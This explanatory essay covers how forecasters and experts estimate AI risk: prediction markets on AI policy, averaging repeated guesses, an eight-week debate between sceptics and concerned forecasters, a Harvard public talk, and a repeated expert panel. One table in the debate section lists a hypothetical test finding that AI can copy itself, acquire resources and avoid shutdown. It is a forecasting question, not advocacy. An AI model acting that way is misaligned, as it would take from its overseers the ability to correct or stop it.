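To learn whether forecasters can estimate causal effects, researchers need to see what would have happened otherwise. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* for this. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and replay it many times. When the institute tested AI models around 2025, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

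The closest thing to a trial of futarchy itself on Manifold was a game of rock-paper-scissors in which traders chose each move through conditional markets. They beat a single opponent 4–3, but a player choosing at random would win such a match half the time.

### Markets on AI policy

Asterisk counted 1,710 Kalshi and Polymarket markets on policy outcomes, with $1.42 billion in trading. Most of that trading was on a handful of questions, including $288 million on whether the US government would shut down and $145 million on whether the US would ban TikTok.

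The Pentagon's decision in early 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk gave traders an AI policy to bet on. According to a later edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the price of a contract on Anthropic reaching a value of $500 billion that year fell from 90 to 76 cents, then recovered to 83. Traders put the chance that the designation would stick at 28%. The prices largely convinced Alexander that the decision would barely harm Anthropic. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that a court in California struck down a parallel designation in August, but a federal appeals court upheld this one in September.

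Markets on proposed rules have far fewer participants. In June 2026, only seven people had traded in Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?*, which was priced at 35%. The market was on whether the federal government would adopt binding rules for models with hacking or biological abilities like those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In an earlier project, the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute asked directly about the effects of AI policies, but an average of only five or six people answered each question.

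Such questions are also hard to word. On Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, users argued over whether a law creates "risk categories" if it only states which systems it covers. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a bet on whether the median in AI Impacts' next survey will exceed 5%. Traders had to ask which survey and which wording would count. The wording matters because the question about losing control of AI already has a median of 10%.

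No government or funder appears to have given a market price as its reason for a decision about AI, though prices could influence officials who never mention them. A writer in Asterisk, who now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, doubts that anyone choosing a regulation could learn much from existing AI markets. The writer adds that Metaculus, a former employer, has tried conditional questions on policies but that decision makers haven't adopted them. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* puts charitable spending on forecasting by funders linked to effective altruism at close to $100 million and argues that it has produced few tangible gains.

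Even a well-funded market compares only the proposals that someone has listed. Alexander notes that the big exchanges omit many of the questions that important disagreements depend on, such as whether selling American chips to China would help it win the AI race. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how, if anyone can add proposals, people could design ones that raise the market price conditional on adoption without creating matching value. It concludes that human reviewers must decide which proposals are listed.

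## Studies of experts who reconsider

An expert who fills in a survey usually answers once, often within minutes, whereas traders in a market can change their minds at any time. An organiser who pays to give experts more time, collect their reasons or have them debate needs to know whether this changes their answers and whether it improves them. This kind of reflection is unrelated to the reflection effect in prospect theory, which concerns gains and losses.

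### Asking the same person twice

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked half the participants for a second, different guess straight away, and the other half three weeks later. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. According to Mind Hacks' *Average guesses to hit the mark* (2008), averaging improved accuracy by 6.5% when the second guess came straight away and by 16% when it came three weeks later.

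Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess by the same person was worth about a tenth as much as a second person's opinion, and a guess three weeks later about a third as much. *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2014), a commentary on their experiment, points out that one person's two guesses are not independent. People also tend to anchor on their first guess when they make the second, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’*.

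Averaging one person's guesses reduces error only up to a point. In an invented example, suppose that lasting beliefs and whatever came to mind that day each add a variance of 50 to a person's error, so one guess has an error variance of 100. The average of two guesses by the same person has a variance of 75, because only the day-to-day part shrinks. The average of guesses by two people with unrelated errors has a variance of 50, which one person could not beat even with a thousand guesses. Records from three large guessing contests with prizes fit this pattern, as the average of many guesses by one person was barely better than the average of two people's guesses.

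Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009) tried to make the second guess more independent without a long wait. They told participants to assume that their first estimate of a historical date was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and then estimate again. Averaging the two estimates helped these participants more than it helped people who simply answered twice, but less than averaging their first estimate with another person's would have.

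However, the prompt can steer the second answer. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons found that asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low made them more likely to give a more extreme second guess in the same direction. This helped when the right answer was extreme and hurt otherwise. An expert who has just given a 1% risk might therefore answer 0.1% when asked this, without having learned anything about the risk.

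The benefit of waiting is also uncertain. When Sara Steegen and colleagues repeated Vul and Pashler's experiment with Flemish psychology students, averaging each person's two guesses helped again, but waiting did not significantly increase the gain over the first guess (Zwaan 2014). Asking scarce experts twice is easy and probably helps a little on factual questions. It should help less on AI risk, where most of an expert's error probably comes from lasting beliefs about the subject.

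### Eight weeks of debate

After the 2022 tournament changed few minds, critics suggested that the participants had not spent enough time on one another's arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), with a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and 11 people concerned about AI, including safety researchers. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

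Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Each had to summarise the other's view, and then the two looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. They also argued on a moderated forum, and the sceptics could question specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic worked 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant worked 31 hours.

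The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse of population or output lasting at least a million years.

| | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Participants who raised their estimate | 0 | 5 |
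| Participants who lowered it | 6 | 4 |

The table leaves out a sceptic who raised an estimate only to correct a typing error. The concerned group's median fell by a fifth and the sceptics' rose by a fifth, so the concerned median went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times. The most worried sceptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the concerned group.

Part of this shift came from the news. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and politicians were starting to pay attention to AI. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the policy response as a reason, and one of them lowered theirs from 60% to 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues had no comparison group that followed the same news without debating, so they could not measure how much the debate contributed.

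### The questions that divided them

Organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might explain the disagreement, and the participants forecast 37 of them. For each question, participants estimated the chance that an event would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen. The table gives group medians for five events that could happen by 2030.

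| Event | Chance of the event (concerned, sceptics) | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens, if not | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 17% | 1%, 0.02% |
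| The US adopts at least four of 12 proposed AI policies | 65%, 15% | 20%, 23% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10%, 20% | 20%, 24% | 0.12%, 0.10% |

The first event, which testers such as the evaluation group METR would judge, was the most promising for reducing disagreement. It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. But the two sides would not converge on a middle estimate. One sceptic, whom the researchers call Blake, put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant, Yael, put it at 22.9%. If testers found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely move, so the gap would widen. If testers found nothing by 2030, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%. Both thought testers were more likely to find nothing, so they expected to disagree slightly less.

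The last event covered several problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November 2026. The sceptics had considered such a result twice as likely as the concerned group had, but neither group expected one to change its estimate much. Funders therefore have reason to doubt that impressive progress in mathematics will settle an argument about whether AI will be dangerous.

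The participants' predictions of how their own views would change were also unreliable. The policy row suggests that the concerned group expected new rules to have little effect on their estimates, but three of its members lowered theirs during the project because politicians were taking AI more seriously.

Thinking longer about a question could turn an increase in estimated risk into a decrease. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on four. One question they answered both ways described two AI disasters within three years, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe at 37% if these disasters happened, up from the group's starting estimate of 25%. After an hour, the median was 17%. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

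A disaster would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. People who think for longer may notice this second effect. Another possible reason is that, in the longer version, the organisers clarified what counted as a disaster caused by AI. A survey that gave people ten minutes would have recorded the opposite conclusion, though the hour-long answer isn't necessarily better.

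### Why so little changed

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the two groups still disagreed. At the end, participants named the best three arguments on each side, and the concerned group and the sceptics each described the other's case much as the other did. Rosenberg and colleagues judged the match themselves, and some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them. But a clearer explanation probably won't persuade people who can already state an argument accurately and still reject it.

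The groups started from different assumptions about which outcome needed explaining. Sceptics tended to ask how many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. If extinction takes five steps, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%. Concerned participants tended to ask how many things must go right for humanity to survive. If survival takes three successes, each with an 80% chance, the risk is about 49%. Both calculations are valid, but debate could not establish which list of steps described the future.

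The groups also wanted different evidence. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with several steps and said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Over eight weeks of discussion, they heard more arguments but saw no demonstrations. Each group would respond most if people like its own members changed their minds. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs.

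*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI risk on a podcast, sorts the disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Rosenberg and colleagues removed most of the definitional disagreement by fixing the meaning of "existential catastrophe". The remaining disagreement was largely causal, about what goals very capable AI would develop and how well society would respond. Causal disagreements may take years of evidence to resolve, much longer than it takes to agree on a definition.

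Consistent forecasters should also expect small changes in their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later moving to 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%. The sceptics therefore had no reason to predict a large increase, though their starting figure may still have been wrong.

Academics who work with their critics report something similar. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants described a change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Scholars rarely abandoned their theories but often developed a more nuanced view of the problem. These are self-reports, and people may not notice or admit that they have changed their minds.

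### What the debate clarified

Much of the dispute was about timing. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100 was 88%, and the sceptics' was 90%. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

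Participants then estimated the chance of several bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. The total was 40% for the median concerned participant and 30% for the median sceptic. For the period before 2100, the figures were 35% and 7.6%. The groups would therefore seem much further apart to a funder who cares mainly about people alive today than to one who gives equal weight to people born centuries from now.

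Sceptics could give low figures and still be concerned. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity call for the same policy response. If others agreed, the two groups might have recommended similar actions, as superforecasters and experts did when they divided money in the tournament. The project didn't test this, because none of its forecasting questions asked how to spend a budget.

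### One evening at Harvard

A single event can change people's views more easily when the arguments are new to them. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, followed by 35 minutes of conversation with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department and 13 minutes of audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and Kestin, covers 89 people who answered the same questions before and after.

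| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean chance | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Mean confidence in their own estimate (1 to 5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |

Because respondents chose from ranges, the median rose by a full range although the mean rose by only six points. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 did not move. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down.

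The pattern fits the idea that arguments move people most when they first hear them, since the participants in the eight-week project mostly knew the arguments already. But the Harvard figures cannot show that the audience's new estimates were more accurate. Without a control group, they also cannot show that the arguments caused all of the change. The self-selected audience may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only before the talk, and their views may have moved differently.

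Kestin did raise objections, such as that language models may understand human goals better because they learn from human writing. But the event was built around the case for alarm, and a talk by a sceptic might have moved the same newcomers the other way. To test this, organisers could randomly assign people to hear one speaker or the other, then ask everyone again a month later. A change in views that depended on the speaker and faded within weeks would be a poor basis for policy.

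### Asking a panel again after nine months

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives some idea of how much people change their answers without an organised debate. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040. They used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", level 8 a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. The institute compared the answers of people who took both surveys.

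The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%, but the experts' average forecast rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. An expert who gave 34% to level 7 and 33% to level 8 would change their most likely level by moving two percentage points from level 7 to level 8. Some of the experts who joined the 53% may also have moved down from level 9.

News about AI, further thought and inconsistency could all have contributed to the change, and their effects are hard to separate. Among experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Inconsistency alone should have produced about as many decreases as increases, so much of the movement may have been random variation around a small shared increase.

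Over nine months of ordinary life, the superforecasters' figure rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut their gap with the experts from 0.36 to 0.17. In contrast, eight weeks of debate left a different disagreement almost unchanged. The comparison is loose because the questions differ and the superforecasters may have seen the experts' earlier forecasts. But news can supply the demonstrations that the sceptics in the debate had asked for, which discussion alone cannot.

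### What different formats record

A survey completed in one sitting records what experts believe at that moment, influenced by the question's wording and what they happen to remember. Such surveys are useful for comparing many people or tracking opinion over time. They are risky for complicated conditional questions because people may notice only one of two opposing effects, as the reversed answer about AI disasters shows.

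Rounds with feedback, as in the Delphi method, show how experts respond to the group's answers. Long debates show which disagreements remain after close examination and what evidence might settle them. These debates are expensive to run, and people who will spend 80 hours arguing about AI may not resemble other experts.

Agreement is a poor measure of success for any of these studies. The eight-week project would have looked far more productive if both groups had settled on 5%. But if the true risk was 20%, the median concerned participant would have given up a correct answer, and if it was 0.1%, the median sceptic would have. When the truth will not be known for decades, organisers can't tell from convergence alone whether a group has moved towards the right answer or away from it.

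Organisers can at least find out why experts change their answers. They should save each expert's first answer, which is also the most independent, and ask everyone who revises it for the reason. With a large enough panel, they could randomly divide the experts into three groups after the first survey. One would answer again a few days later with no new material, one would first read the best arguments on both sides, and one would answer again only after several months. The first group would show how much answers vary without new material, the second how much the arguments add to that variation, and the third the effect of time, including any news. Questions that resolve within a year would also show whether the revised forecasts were more accurate than the first ones.
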